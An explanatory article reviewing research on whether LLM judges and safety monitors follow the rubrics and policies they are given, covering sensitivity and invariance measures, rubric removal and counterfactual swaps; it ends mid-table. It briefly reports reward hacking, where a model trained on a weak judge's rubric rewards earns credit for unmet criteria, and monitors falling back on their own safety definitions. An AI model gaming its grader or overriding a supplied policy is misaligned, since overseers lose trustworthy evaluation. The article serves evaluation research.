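# Verifying that an LLM judge followed the rubric it was given

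## What does it mean for an LLM judge to follow a rubric?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prompted to assess a text. It may score an essay out of ten, pick the better of two answers, or decide whether a medical reply contains a required warning. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trace the appeal of LLM judges to the limits of the alternatives. Expert graders are thorough, but slow and expensive. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, are cheap but miss most of what makes writing good. A language model is also cheap, and it accepts instructions in ordinary language about what to look for.

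Those instructions are the rubric. The term comes from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, apply it to language models, where it means a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. Each criterion is a single requirement. Some rubrics require one overall judgment, some require separate scores for accuracy and clarity, and some consist entirely of yes-or-no items. A rubric may also weight its criteria or describe what distinguishes a 3 from a 4.

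A monitor, or guardrail model, is a judge that checks conversations, images or actions against a safety policy. The policy is its rubric, and the policy's rules are the criteria. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama Guard as one example, which sorts user messages and model replies into categories such as violence and hate speech. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) examines monitors that read a written policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then return "safe" or "unsafe".

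A judge prompt can be very short. This one condenses a format from Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, with an invented task:

> Decide whether the response meets the criterion. Start with "yes" or "no", then explain in one sentence. Task: advise a parent on treating a two-year-old's fever at home. Response: "Offer plenty of fluids, dress her lightly and let her rest." Criterion: the response explains when to take the child to a doctor.

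The right verdict is "no". The advice is sensible and kindly put, and a judge working from a general impression would probably pass it.

Verdicts like this one are used in benchmarks, training and moderation. HealthBench, for example, pairs each of about 5,000 health conversations with criteria that clinicians wrote, and an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*). If the rubric doesn't affect the judge's verdicts, the scores look no different. The benchmark then ranks models by the judge's own preferences but presents the ranking as based on the clinicians' criteria, and a monitor enforces a policy that nobody wrote. The problem is worst in training, because the model adapts to whatever the judge rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small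 model Qwen2.5-7B on rewards from GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap judge, and had three stronger models recheck the criteria that the judge newly credited. The share of new credits that all three rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over training. The most common error was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer supplied only one.

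### Scores, comparisons and reference answers

A judge can score one answer by itself or compare two and name the better. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, recommend comparison where the differences are subtle, and Gu and colleagues cite evidence that models agree with human graders more often when comparing than when scoring. The two formats can give different results. According to Li and colleagues, a judge may score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, then prefer B when comparing the two. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Comparison is a weaker test of whether the rubric matters, because random guessing is right half the time and the answer that is better in general is often also better under the rubric.

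The standard can also be a reference answer, such as a correct translation or a known numerical result, against which the judge checks the response. A judge given only criteria has to work out for itself what would satisfy them, which makes it unreliable on subjects the model doesn't know well. A reference answer leaves less room for interpretation, but it may be only one of many good answers. Rubrics, policies and reference answers are all specifications, meaning standards that someone else gives the judge, and a judge can disregard any of them.

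Either software or the judge can combine the criteria into a score. In the training runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, the judge returned a 1 or a 0 for each criterion and software calculated the reward. When all weights are positive, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight, so an answer that meets the first and third of three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2 earns 7/10. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, sends each criterion in a separate call so that a good impression on one doesn't affect how the judge grades the others. Other judges receive the whole rubric, including the weights, and return a single number, so nobody can inspect how they weighed the criteria.

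### Sensitivity and invariance

We can write the verdict as J(x, y, r), where x is the task, y the response and r the rubric. The claim that the judge followed the rubric is a claim about how J depends on r. A single verdict can't establish this, because the judge might have returned "no" on the fever advice because of the criterion, or because it returns "no" for most things.

So hold x and y fixed and edit r. Sometimes the edit ought to change the verdict. Replace the criterion in the example with "the response suggests something to do at home", and the right answer becomes "yes". Write v*(x, y, r) for the correct verdict, and take pairs of rubrics r and r′ for which the correct verdicts differ. Sensitivity is how often the judge makes the change correctly:

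sensitivity = Pr[ J(x, y, r) = v*(x, y, r) and J(x, y, r′) = v*(x, y, r′) ]

(Not every change of meaning calls for a change of verdict. Add a demand for politeness to the original criterion and the fever advice still fails.)

Other edits ought to do nothing. "The response explains when to take the child to a doctor" and "the response makes clear at what point the child should see a doctor" ask for the same thing, and in a longer rubric it should not matter whether the criterion comes first or fifth. For a rubric r″ with the same meaning as r,

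invariance = Pr[ J(x, y, r) = J(x, y, r″) ]

A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that always answers "no" has perfect invariance and zero sensitivity. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a looser measure of sensitivity than the one above, counting any change of verdict. Under that measure, a judge that flips at every edit scores 1 on sensitivity and 0 on invariance. Both judges are useless, yet each gets 0.5 if the two scores are averaged. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither score limits the other, so a long record of stable verdicts isn't evidence for or against sensitivity.

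Their measurements across seven judges show a large gap between invariance (0.945) and sensitivity (0.319). Unlike the experiment described here, theirs kept the criterion fixed (whether a scientific claim overreaches its evidence) and edited the claim, for instance by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The results are good evidence that a judge can be consistent yet miss changes that should alter its verdict, but only indirect evidence about whether judges follow rubrics.

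Any such test also needs a baseline, because language models sometimes give contradictory answers to an identical prompt. Weng and colleagues run each prompt three times to measure how often the answers disagree, then subtract that rate from the disagreement rate for reworded prompts. If a judge's verdict changes on 4% of identical prompts and 6% of reworded ones, the rewording accounts for about two percentage points.

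### Ignoring, misreading and underweighting

A judge can fail to follow a rubric in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

- Ignoring a criterion: the rubric required output in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English output because it matched the language of the user's prompt.
- Misreading a criterion: Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that did describe the required code filters, because the answer never called them a "necessary" safeguard, which the rubric had not asked for.
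- Giving a criterion too little weight: the rubric assigns 70 points to accuracy and 30 to style, and a graceful essay with a false central claim gets 85.

The first two are real errors that Peng and colleagues recorded, and the third is invented. You can rarely tell from one wrong verdict which failure produced it. Editing the rubric is a better way to tell them apart. Deleting an ignored criterion changes nothing, while deleting a misread one changes verdicts on the wrong answers. Deleting an underweighted criterion moves the score in the right direction, but not far enough.

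Many wrong verdicts have another cause. The judge may overlook a passage in a long report, or the criterion may be too vague for anyone to apply. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of their source criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. On the remaining criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes. Their sets of errors overlapped by 16.1% on average for research reports and 20.6% for coding work. Bad wording would presumably have caused all three to err on the same criteria, so most of the errors seem to come from the judges, at least in this filtered collection.

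### Why agreement with human graders cannot settle the matter

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) still describes human alignment as a central criterion. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports an early and much-cited comparison by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time.

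Suppose human graders apply a rubric perfectly to 100 answers, passing or failing each one. Good answers tend to satisfy rubrics, so suppose also that grading by general quality gives the same verdict as the rubric on 80 of them. The two verdicts conflict on the other 20, which include the fever advice. Now consider two LLM judges. One never uses the rubric and grades general quality without error. The other uses the rubric on every answer but gets a random fifth of the verdicts wrong.

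| Correct verdicts | 80 answers where quality and rubric agree | 20 answers where they conflict | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that never uses the rubric | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Judge that follows the rubric, with slips | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Both agree with the graders 80% of the time. The first scores 0% exactly where the rubric matters.

A high enough overall accuracy would rule out the first judge. If a fraction c of the answers are conflicts, where quality and the rubric disagree, and overall accuracy is A, then accuracy on the conflicts must be at least (A − (1 − c)) / c. With c at 0.2, a judge that scores 95% overall gets at least 75% of the conflicts right, while one that scores 80% may get none right. But c is usually unknown, because someone would have to go through the answers and mark the conflicts. If only 5% of the answers are conflicts, a judge could score 95% overall and still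 get every conflict wrong.

Real test sets allow shortcuts of this sort. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only surface features of the answers, and these matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a standard set of chat comparisons. Lopsided labels allow another shortcut. In the coding half of the collection by Peng and colleagues, 698 of 843 criteria were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues correct for this by averaging the accuracy on met criteria with the accuracy on unmet criteria, which gives that judge 50%. By this measure, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding work and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, close to the human annotators' scores. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller and older model, scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than guessing. Strong current models can evidently check a single clear criterion,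 but correcting for lopsided labels does not by itself add cases where an answer's quality and the rubric conflict.

The human scores may be unsound too, which is the central point of a critique by Chehbouni and colleagues. They borrow from the social sciences the distinction between reliability (a repeated measurement gives the same result) and validity (it measures what it claims to measure). They question four assumptions behind the use of LLM judges: that the judges can stand in for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they are cheap. On the first assumption, they find that early studies mostly argued for validity from correlation with human scores, without examining what those scores measured. Their example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human-rated news summaries, whose annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 under a written definition. Of three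 later papers on LLM judges, one provided no definition of fluency to its judge, another used a new definition and a scale of 1 to 3, and the third kept the original definition but added a confused reference to "disfluency". If a judge matches human raters who used a different definition, it is hard to attribute the match to the definition in the judge's prompt.

On the second assumption, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites experiments in which models fell back on their own interpretation of criteria, conflated separate criteria such as fluency and relevance, and gave some far more weight than others. It is a 2025 position paper with no new experiments, so it is a better guide to how people validate judges than to how the newest judges behave. But its criticism of validation applies regardless of the model. Agreement is measured under a single rubric, so it can't show whether the judge would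 have reached the same verdicts under a different one. A counterfactual rubric swap tests this by keeping the response the same and supplying a rubric that demands the opposite verdict. When Bagaria and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge, most of its verdicts did not change.

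## What happens to the verdict when the rubric is removed or reversed?

The simplest way to test whether a judge uses its rubric is to remove the rubric and see what changes. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Evaluator* with seven models and four levels of instruction.

At the lowest level the judge got no instructions at all. The researchers measured the perplexity of the text instead, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts it. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token after reading the task and everything before that token,

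perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p_i )

The lowest level tested whether perplexity alone, which is low for predictable prose, would track human ratings. At the next level, the prompt only asked for a rating of the response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The third level also named a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The highest level supplied the full rubric, which defined logicality as how far a story obeys common sense and described every score, starting with a story "full of absurd things" at 1.

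The texts came from eight public datasets in which people had rated responses on 34 criteria in all. They included news summaries (SummEval), conversations (TopicalChat), stories (Hanna and TheNextChapter) and step-by-step reasoning (Roscoe). The table gives the Pearson correlation between each model's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Judge | Perplexity, no prompt | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
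|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Prometheus-2 | 0.333 | – | – | 0.266 |

Averaged over the six models with results for all three prompts, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.30 to 0.34 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.36 with the full rubric. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge of the seven, adding the definitions and score descriptions raised the correlation by only 0.001. Phi-3 did worse with them. Mistral and Prometheus-2 matched the human ratings best when they weren't asked to judge at all.

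GPT-4 Turbo did best with the full rubric, though by a small margin, so *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) reads too much into the study when it cites it as finding that the best judges perform better without instructions or rubrics. The study's measure, correlation with human ratings, also doesn't capture every effect of a rubric. If the full rubric made a judge one point harsher on every text, every score would change but the correlation would stay the same.

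A model can often guess the standard human raters used from the criterion's name. Fluency, for example, means much the same thing inside a rubric as outside one. The full rubric helped most where guessing is harder. On TheNextChapter, which has less usual criteria for stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric. On Roscoe, where annotators marked faults such as a missing step, it rose from 0.294 to 0.392. On TopicalChat, it rose only from 0.421 to 0.426. On some criteria, the obstacle was the judge's ability. Describing what a score of 1 looks like doesn't help a judge that can't tell the solution is wrong. For logical correctness, GPT-4 correlated with the human ratings at 0.68 and Llama 3 70B at 0.34, and every model except GPT-4 tended to give wrong solutions high scores.

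All seven models are old now. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, October 2026) removed the rubric for Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and found a much larger effect. The judges graded reports on security weaknesses that the researchers had planted in simulated cloud accounts, so the researchers knew which reports were right. Of the 72 reports, 24 were correct and 48 had a single flaw: a missed finding, an invented one, a finding attached to the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact.

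With no rubric, all three judges passed every correct report, but they also passed most of the reports with a missed finding. Sonnet passed all of them, Haiku 83% and Opus 75%. Given six hand-written yes-or-no checks, Sonnet failed every flawed report and still passed 95.8% of the correct ones. With four checks it failed 74% of the flawed reports, and with two it failed 52%, while its pass rate for correct reports stayed the same.

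Asgari and colleagues also report a case where a rubric changed many verdicts and made agreement worse. RAGTruth is a set of answers and summaries in which people have marked statements that the sources don't support. Without a rubric, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the faithful responses and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. With ten general checks written by Opus, it passed 41.2% and caught 95.0%, so the average of the two rates fell from 84% to 68%. Much of the drop came from the scoring rule, which failed a response for a single "no". When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses. Someone who looked only at agreement would correctly conclude that Sonnet does about as well or better without the rubric, but might wrongly conclude that the rubric has little effect on its verdicts.

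### Why reversal is a sharper test

Removing the rubric has a more basic weakness. Without a rubric there is no correct verdict, so if the verdict changes, we can't tell whether it changed in the right direction. If it stays the same, the judge may have ignored the rubric when it had one, or its own standard may happen to agree with the rubric.

A counterfactual rubric swap avoids both problems because the two rubrics require opposite verdicts on the same material. A judge that ignores the rubric, no matter how good its taste is, gives the same verdict both times, so its accuracy over the pair is 50% and its sensitivity to the rubric is zero.

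Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a large early collection of paired drafts in which the better draft depends on the criterion. One item asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The draft about nutrition and history should win if the criterion is verified nutritional and historical facts, and the draft about economics should win if it is the effect on the food industry. With no criterion, every model they tried was right about half the time. With one, GPT-4 Turbo was right 90.1% of the time, Llama 3 70B Instruct 92.5% and the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct 85.0%. People were right 97% of the time on a sample of 100. GPT-4 Turbo had written the items, and the researchers deliberately kept them easy. When the prompt described a situation and left the judge to work out what mattered, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy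 fell to 74.8%.

So even a small model from 2024 could follow a swap of criteria, provided both were reasonable. Pitis and colleagues then tried an unreasonable criterion on pairs from Preference Bench, where one answer is better by ordinary standards. They told the judges to look for bad examples and rate poor responses higher. A judge that followed this instruction would have reversed nearly all its choices. Llama 3 8B Instruct agreed with the ordinary preference 88.3% of the time without the instruction and 86.5% of the time with it. But GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85.4% to 30.9%.

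A milder version of the same pull appears in ordinary chat data. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that visitors to the comparison website LMArena had voted on. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria favoring each answer. Without any criteria, the small model Qwen3-4B agreed with the voters 59.5% of the time. With criteria, GPT-4.1 chose the answer they favored 95.7% of the time when it was the voters' choice and 89.3% of the time when it was the other answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%.

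Because each pair of figures covers the same answers, it puts limits on sensitivity. GPT-4.1 must have been right under both sets of criteria on at least 95.7 + 89.3 − 100 = 85.0% of the pairs, and on at most 89.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lies between 78.4% and 83.3%. These are respectable scores, though GPT-4o had read both answers before it wrote the criteria, which probably made them easier to apply than a rubric written in advance. The gap between the two directions is also something that training can remove. A model of four billion parameters that Jia and colleagues trained on such pairs scored 97.0% in one direction and 97.5% in the other. (*Multi-Crit* (2025) uses the same design for judges that also look at images, with people choosing the winner under each criterion.)

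This test works only if the reversed criterion is the exact negation of the original. The criterion for the fever advice is that the response explains when to take the child to a doctor, and its negation is that the response does *not* explain this. Exactly one of these is true of any response, so the correct verdict has to change. But someone asked to reverse the criterion might write "the response tells the parent that there is no need for a doctor". The fever advice fails both this criterion and the original, so a judge that answers "no" both times is right, though a careless test would count it as stuck. Logicians call two statements contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false, and contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, which is why only contradictories guarantee a change of verdict.

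When a judge compares two answers, the rubric may not determine which is better. If it requires accuracy and brevity without ranking them, and one answer is more accurate while the other is shorter, neither wins under the rubric. An edit to the rubric's wording should then reverse the verdict only if it settles the trade-off. Judges often name a winner anyway. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that in 29.8% of 400 such conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner without stating the trade-off it relied on.

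### Criterion families

Uyar's *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence* combines the swap with meaning-preserving changes, so one experiment measures both sensitivity and invariance. Uyar is an independent researcher, the paper does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference, and the two judges are modest open models from 2024. The design still deserves attention because it exposes several ways a judge can look better or worse than it is.

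The unit is a *criterion family*. It fixes a task and two candidate answers, and varies the criterion:

1. A base criterion, under which one candidate should win.
2. Two paraphrases of it, under which the same candidate should win.
3. A counterfactual criterion, under which the other candidate should win.

The judge sees each of the four variants twice, once with each candidate in first place, which makes eight prompts per family. It doesn't write anything. Uyar reads off the probability that the model's next token would be "A" or "B", the labels of the first and second candidate, and averages the logarithms over the two orders. For a candidate c,

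S(c) = ½ [ log p(c's label, with c in first place) + log p(c's label, with c in second place) ]

The candidate with the higher S is the verdict, and a tie counts as wrong.

The harder of the two test sets, BioRubric, contains pairs of two-sentence biographies built from the public database Wikidata. Both biographies in a pair are true and share an occupation, but they differ in one fact, such as an award, a notable work or a field. The rubric gives more weight to one of these facts. Knowing about the person doesn't help the judge choose, and neither biography is better in general.

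One pair concerns the author Loretta Graziano Breuning. One biography gives her field as happiness and the other gives it as management. The base rubric rewards happiness more, and the counterfactual rewards management more. A judge that follows the rubric should produce these labels:

| Variant | Correct winner | Label if happiness comes first | Label if management comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
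| Base | Happiness | A | B |
| Paraphrase 1 | Happiness | A | B |
| Paraphrase 2 | Happiness | A | B |
| Counterfactual | Management | B | A |

A judge that always picked the happiness biography would get the top three rows right and the last one wrong. A judge that always picked the first option would answer "A" to all eight prompts and be right on four, one in each row.

On all four variants, Llama-3.1-8B's choice depended on which biography came first. After averaging over the two orders, it preferred management under the base rubric and happiness under the counterfactual, which is the wrong way round both times. To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose that under the base rubric the model gives "A" a probability of 0.80 when happiness comes first and 0.82 when management comes first, so it picks the first biography in both cases. Management still wins on average,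 because it scores ½(log 0.82 + log 0.20) = −0.90 and happiness scores ½(log 0.80 + log 0.18) = −0.97. The apparent preference for management comes from a difference of two percentage points in how strongly the model favors the first biography. The verdict did change when the rubric changed, so a test that counts any change as sensitivity would have scored the Breuning family as a success.

Uyar's measures avoid that by checking every verdict against the correct one:

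base accuracy = share of families with the base verdict right

group fidelity = share of families with all four verdicts right

sensitivity = families with base and counterfactual right ÷ families with base right

invariance = families with base and both paraphrases right ÷ families with base right

The results cover 600 BioRubric families. The "strict" rows use a prompt with a more forceful instruction to follow the criterion. The column for independent errors shows the base accuracy raised to the fourth power, which is the group fidelity we would see if errors were independent and equally likely on every variant.

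| Judge and prompt | Base accuracy | Group fidelity | If errors were independent | Sensitivity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, standard | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.38 | 0.740 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, strict | 0.863 | 0.670 | 0.55 | 0.849 | 0.927 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.28 | 0.429 | 0.775 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, strict | 0.577 | 0.132 | 0.11 | 0.399 | 0.676 |

Uyar's main result is the drop from base accuracy to group fidelity, from 0.783 to 0.498 for Qwen and from 0.727 to 0.217 for Llama. Some of that drop occurs because group fidelity requires being right four times. Under the standard prompt, Qwen scores higher on group fidelity than it would if its errors were independent, so its mistakes cluster in certain families. Llama scores lower than it would with independent errors, as you'd expect if being right on the base often goes with being wrong on the counterfactual.

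We can separate the two effects by first leaving out the counterfactual. Multiplying base accuracy by invariance gives the share of families in which the judge got all three variants with the same meaning right: 70% for Qwen and 56% for Llama. If errors were independent, the shares would be 48% and 38%, so both judges are fairly consistent across paraphrases. Requiring the judge to get the counterfactual right as well lowers the share by another 20 points for Qwen and 35 for Llama. The evidence of insensitivity is these drops rather than the larger headline gaps of 29 and 51 points. Multiplying base accuracy by sensitivity gives the share of all families in which the judge was right under both opposing rubrics, which is 58% for Qwen and only 31% for Llama.

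Under the standard prompt, the choice also depended on which biography came first, in 29% of variants for Qwen and 94% for Llama. Llama's choice was unaffected by order in only one of the 600 families. Its averaged verdicts are mostly what remains after two contradictory answers cancel out, so they are weak evidence of how it understood the rubric. In the 184 families where order never changed Qwen's choice, the gap between base accuracy and group fidelity was still 0.217, compared with 0.315 in the others. Order effects therefore widen Qwen's gap but don't fully explain it.

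Uyar also examined 50 failures per judge by hand and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to candidate order. Only 15 of Qwen's and 3 of Llama's were classed as plain failures to apply the criterion. But Uyar counted any failure that showed both problems as an order effect, so the audit can't show that plain failures are rare. Uyar also cautions that the categories describe what was visible in the output.

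The strict prompt helped Qwen on every measure but hurt Llama on nearly every one, and Llama picked the first biography 99.4% of the time under it. Both models did far better on Uyar's other test set, where the criterion is an answer key and the counterfactual swaps in a different key. Under the standard prompt, they got every base verdict right, with group fidelity of 0.983 and 0.972. Matching an answer to a key is evidently much easier for them than weighing two true facts by their points.

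The judges had to answer in a single token, with no chance to reason first, which limits how far these results carry over. Reasoning may matter a great deal for a task like this. Pan and colleagues gave open models the winner on each criterion and an explicit rule for combining them. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 conflict cases, while six without reasoning broke it in 9% to 81% of such cases.

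### Reversed criteria on medical answers

Bagaria and colleagues tested how a judge's verdicts change when HealthBench criteria are reversed. They sampled 1,000 conversations, with answers from two small models, Gemma and Llama. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote a reversed version of each criterion, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each answer under both versions. Its verdict changed for 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

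When the judge returned the same verdict under both versions of the criterion, that verdict was nearly always "violated". For Gemma's answers, it returned "violated" under both versions 824 times and "satisfied" under both 8 times. For Llama's answers, the counts were 646 and 31. If the judge had simply judged each answer before applying the criterion, it would probably have repeated "satisfied" for the good answers and "violated" only for the bad ones.

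Two explanations fit such a lopsided split. Qwen2.5-7B may say "violated" to almost anything, or many of Mistral's reversals may have been contraries, like the one about not needing a doctor. Contraries can't both be true but can both be false, so a faultless judge would produce the same pattern by correctly answering "violated" twice. Bagaria and colleagues checked that the meaning was reversed as intended, but contraries would pass that check, and they don't report how many of the pairs were exact opposites.

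How much does this matter? Let e be the share of pairs in which the verdict really ought to change, s the rate at which it changes in those pairs, and f the rate at which it changes in the rest. Then

observed rate of change = e·s + (1 − e)·f

If every reversal was exact, e is 1 and s is the reported 16.8%. If, as an illustrative guess, only 40% were exact and the verdict changed by accident in 5% of the others, s is (0.168 − 0.03) / 0.4, or about 35%. That would still be poor, but it is about twice the published figure.

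Some verdicts may have changed by chance, because the models ran at temperature 1.0, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output. The experiment counted any change of verdict as the desired one, so chance could only raise the judge's score. A second run with identical prompts would have shown how much of the 16.8% was due to chance. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), which reverses the numbering of a rubric's score levels, includes that baseline.

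The companion experiment reversed the response and kept the criterion the same. For 493 conversations, Mistral-7B wrote one answer that was supposed to satisfy the criterion and one that was supposed to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B passed the first and failed the second in 37.7% of cases, did the opposite in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the remaining 44%. Tossing a coin for each verdict would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so the judge was not very far from chance even with the rubric unchanged. Either it is too weak to apply these medical criteria, or Mistral-7B often failed to write the answers the prompt called for, or both. In any case, the judge's low score on the rubric swap isn't much evidence that it neglects the rubric specifically. The experiment does show that a small judge can produce a full set of plausible-looking HealthBench grades with verdicts that barely depend on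 the answers.

### Predicting the verdict without seeing the answer

For a second line of evidence, Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Qwen2.5-7B's verdict from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. They used PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, training it on four-fifths of roughly 43,000 criteria labeled with the judge's verdicts and testing it on the rest.

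The classifier's accuracy on "satisfied" and "violated", averaged equally, ranged from 80% for Gemma's answers to 88% for those of a medical version of Llama, where guessing would give 50%. Its raw accuracy was less impressive. It scored 82.6% for Gemma's answers, while always guessing the more common verdict would have scored 89.4% on the main HealthBench set.

Someone could predict even a perfect judge's grades without reading the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Nearly every reply about a child's fever mentions fluids, but few give the right dose of paracetamol for the child's weight. Suppose half of all criteria are easy, so that 90% of answers meet each one, and half are hard, so that 10% do. A classifier that learned to tell easy criteria from hard ones would predict a perfect judge's verdicts with 90% accuracy. Difficulty alone could therefore produce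 scores of 80% to 88%.

Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as their reason for running the swaps. Training the same classifier on clinicians' verdicts about the same answers would be a more direct check. If the criterion's wording predicted the judge's verdicts better than the clinicians', the difference would suggest that the judge was taking shortcuts. Shortcuts are possible because words such as "fail" and "not" are more common in the criteria that Qwen2.5-7B marked as violated, and those criteria are longer on average. But longer criteria are usually harder to satisfy, so the difference in length could arise without a shortcut.

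This result is also odd evidence that judges ignore rubrics. If the criterion's wording largely determines the verdict, the judge is responding to the criterion and may be neglecting the answer instead.

### Damaging the response

*RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, tests whether judges neglect the answer they are grading. It leaves the rubric unchanged and degrades the response by reversing the meaning of statements, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant text. Its two benchmarks are HealthBench and WildBench, which covers general questions. Reversing statements lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Adding irrelevant text lowered them much less. Scores often did not fall by even a quarter until more than 35% of the sentences had been altered.

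The graders in *RubricRobustness* tolerated filler, which may be evidence that they followed their rubrics. If no criterion forbids irrelevant material, an answer with two added paragraphs about garden furniture still meets every criterion it met before, so a judge that follows the rubric has to give it the same score. A judge going by its general impression would have marked it down. The paper's plain-language summary describes this tolerance as a blind spot in the graders, which is fair for the benchmark as a whole, since a medical answer shouldn't be one-third filler. But if the graders were following their rubrics, the fault lies in what the criteria leave out, and Sharma and colleagues do present their tool as a check on the coverage of rubrics.

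For a similar reason, the sharp drop in scores when statements are reversed is weak evidence that the judge followed the rubric. A medical answer with its facts reversed is worse under the rubric and under any other sensible standard, so a judge that had never seen the rubric would also lower its score. Damaging the response mainly catches a judge that doesn't read the answer.

### Newer judges

Most of these swaps used models that few people would now pick as judges. No published test on the strongest models of late 2026 seems to have exact reversals, a known correct verdict under each rubric and a baseline for randomness. The closest test is by Asgari and colleagues, who graded the same security reports against the six hand-written checks and against twelve checks that Opus 5.5 wrote for each simulated environment. Depending on the judge, 95.8% to 100% of the correct reports passed the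 hand-written checks, and 0% to 4.2% passed the Opus checks.

Nearly all the failures came from checks that required something the task had never called for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. The reports didn't contain it, so "fail" was the correct verdict under that list, although the list was unreasonable. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5 all returned "fail", even though each had passed every one of those reports without a rubric. Sonnet's two pass rates mean that its verdict changed on at least nine in ten of the correct reports, far more than 16.8%.

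This test is small, with 24 correct reports and judges from a single company, and the new rubric only added demands. Noticing that a required item is missing is perhaps the easiest task for a judge. Applying a standard that contradicts its training is harder, and there the newer models seem to follow the rubric less reliably. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, definitions of safety that departed from the usual one, and found that the judges mostly kept to the usual one.

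## Do judges put their own beliefs above the standard they are given?

The judges that kept to the usual definition of safety showed prior bias: they relied on beliefs or preferences learned in training instead of the supplied specification. Prior bias is hard to measure with a word like "safe", because nobody can say exactly what definition the judge brought with it. Facts are easier. You can ask a model who won a prize, then have it grade answers against a different name. (Uyar's biography test can't do this, because both candidates are true.)

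Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on thirteen judges in *Judging Against the Reference*. One question was who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup. The researchers replaced the reference answer, Gianluigi Buffon, with Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judges then graded a sentence that named Joyce John II as the winner. The sentence matched the new reference, so the right grade was "correct", whatever the judge believed about who won.

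Each question has a true reference and a false one, and a candidate answer written to match each, which makes four pairings of reference and answer. The last three columns of this table show how a judge would grade each pairing if it followed a different rule than the one it was given.

| Reference | Candidate | Right grade | Uses only its own knowledge | Requires a match and truth | Accepts a match or truth |
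|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
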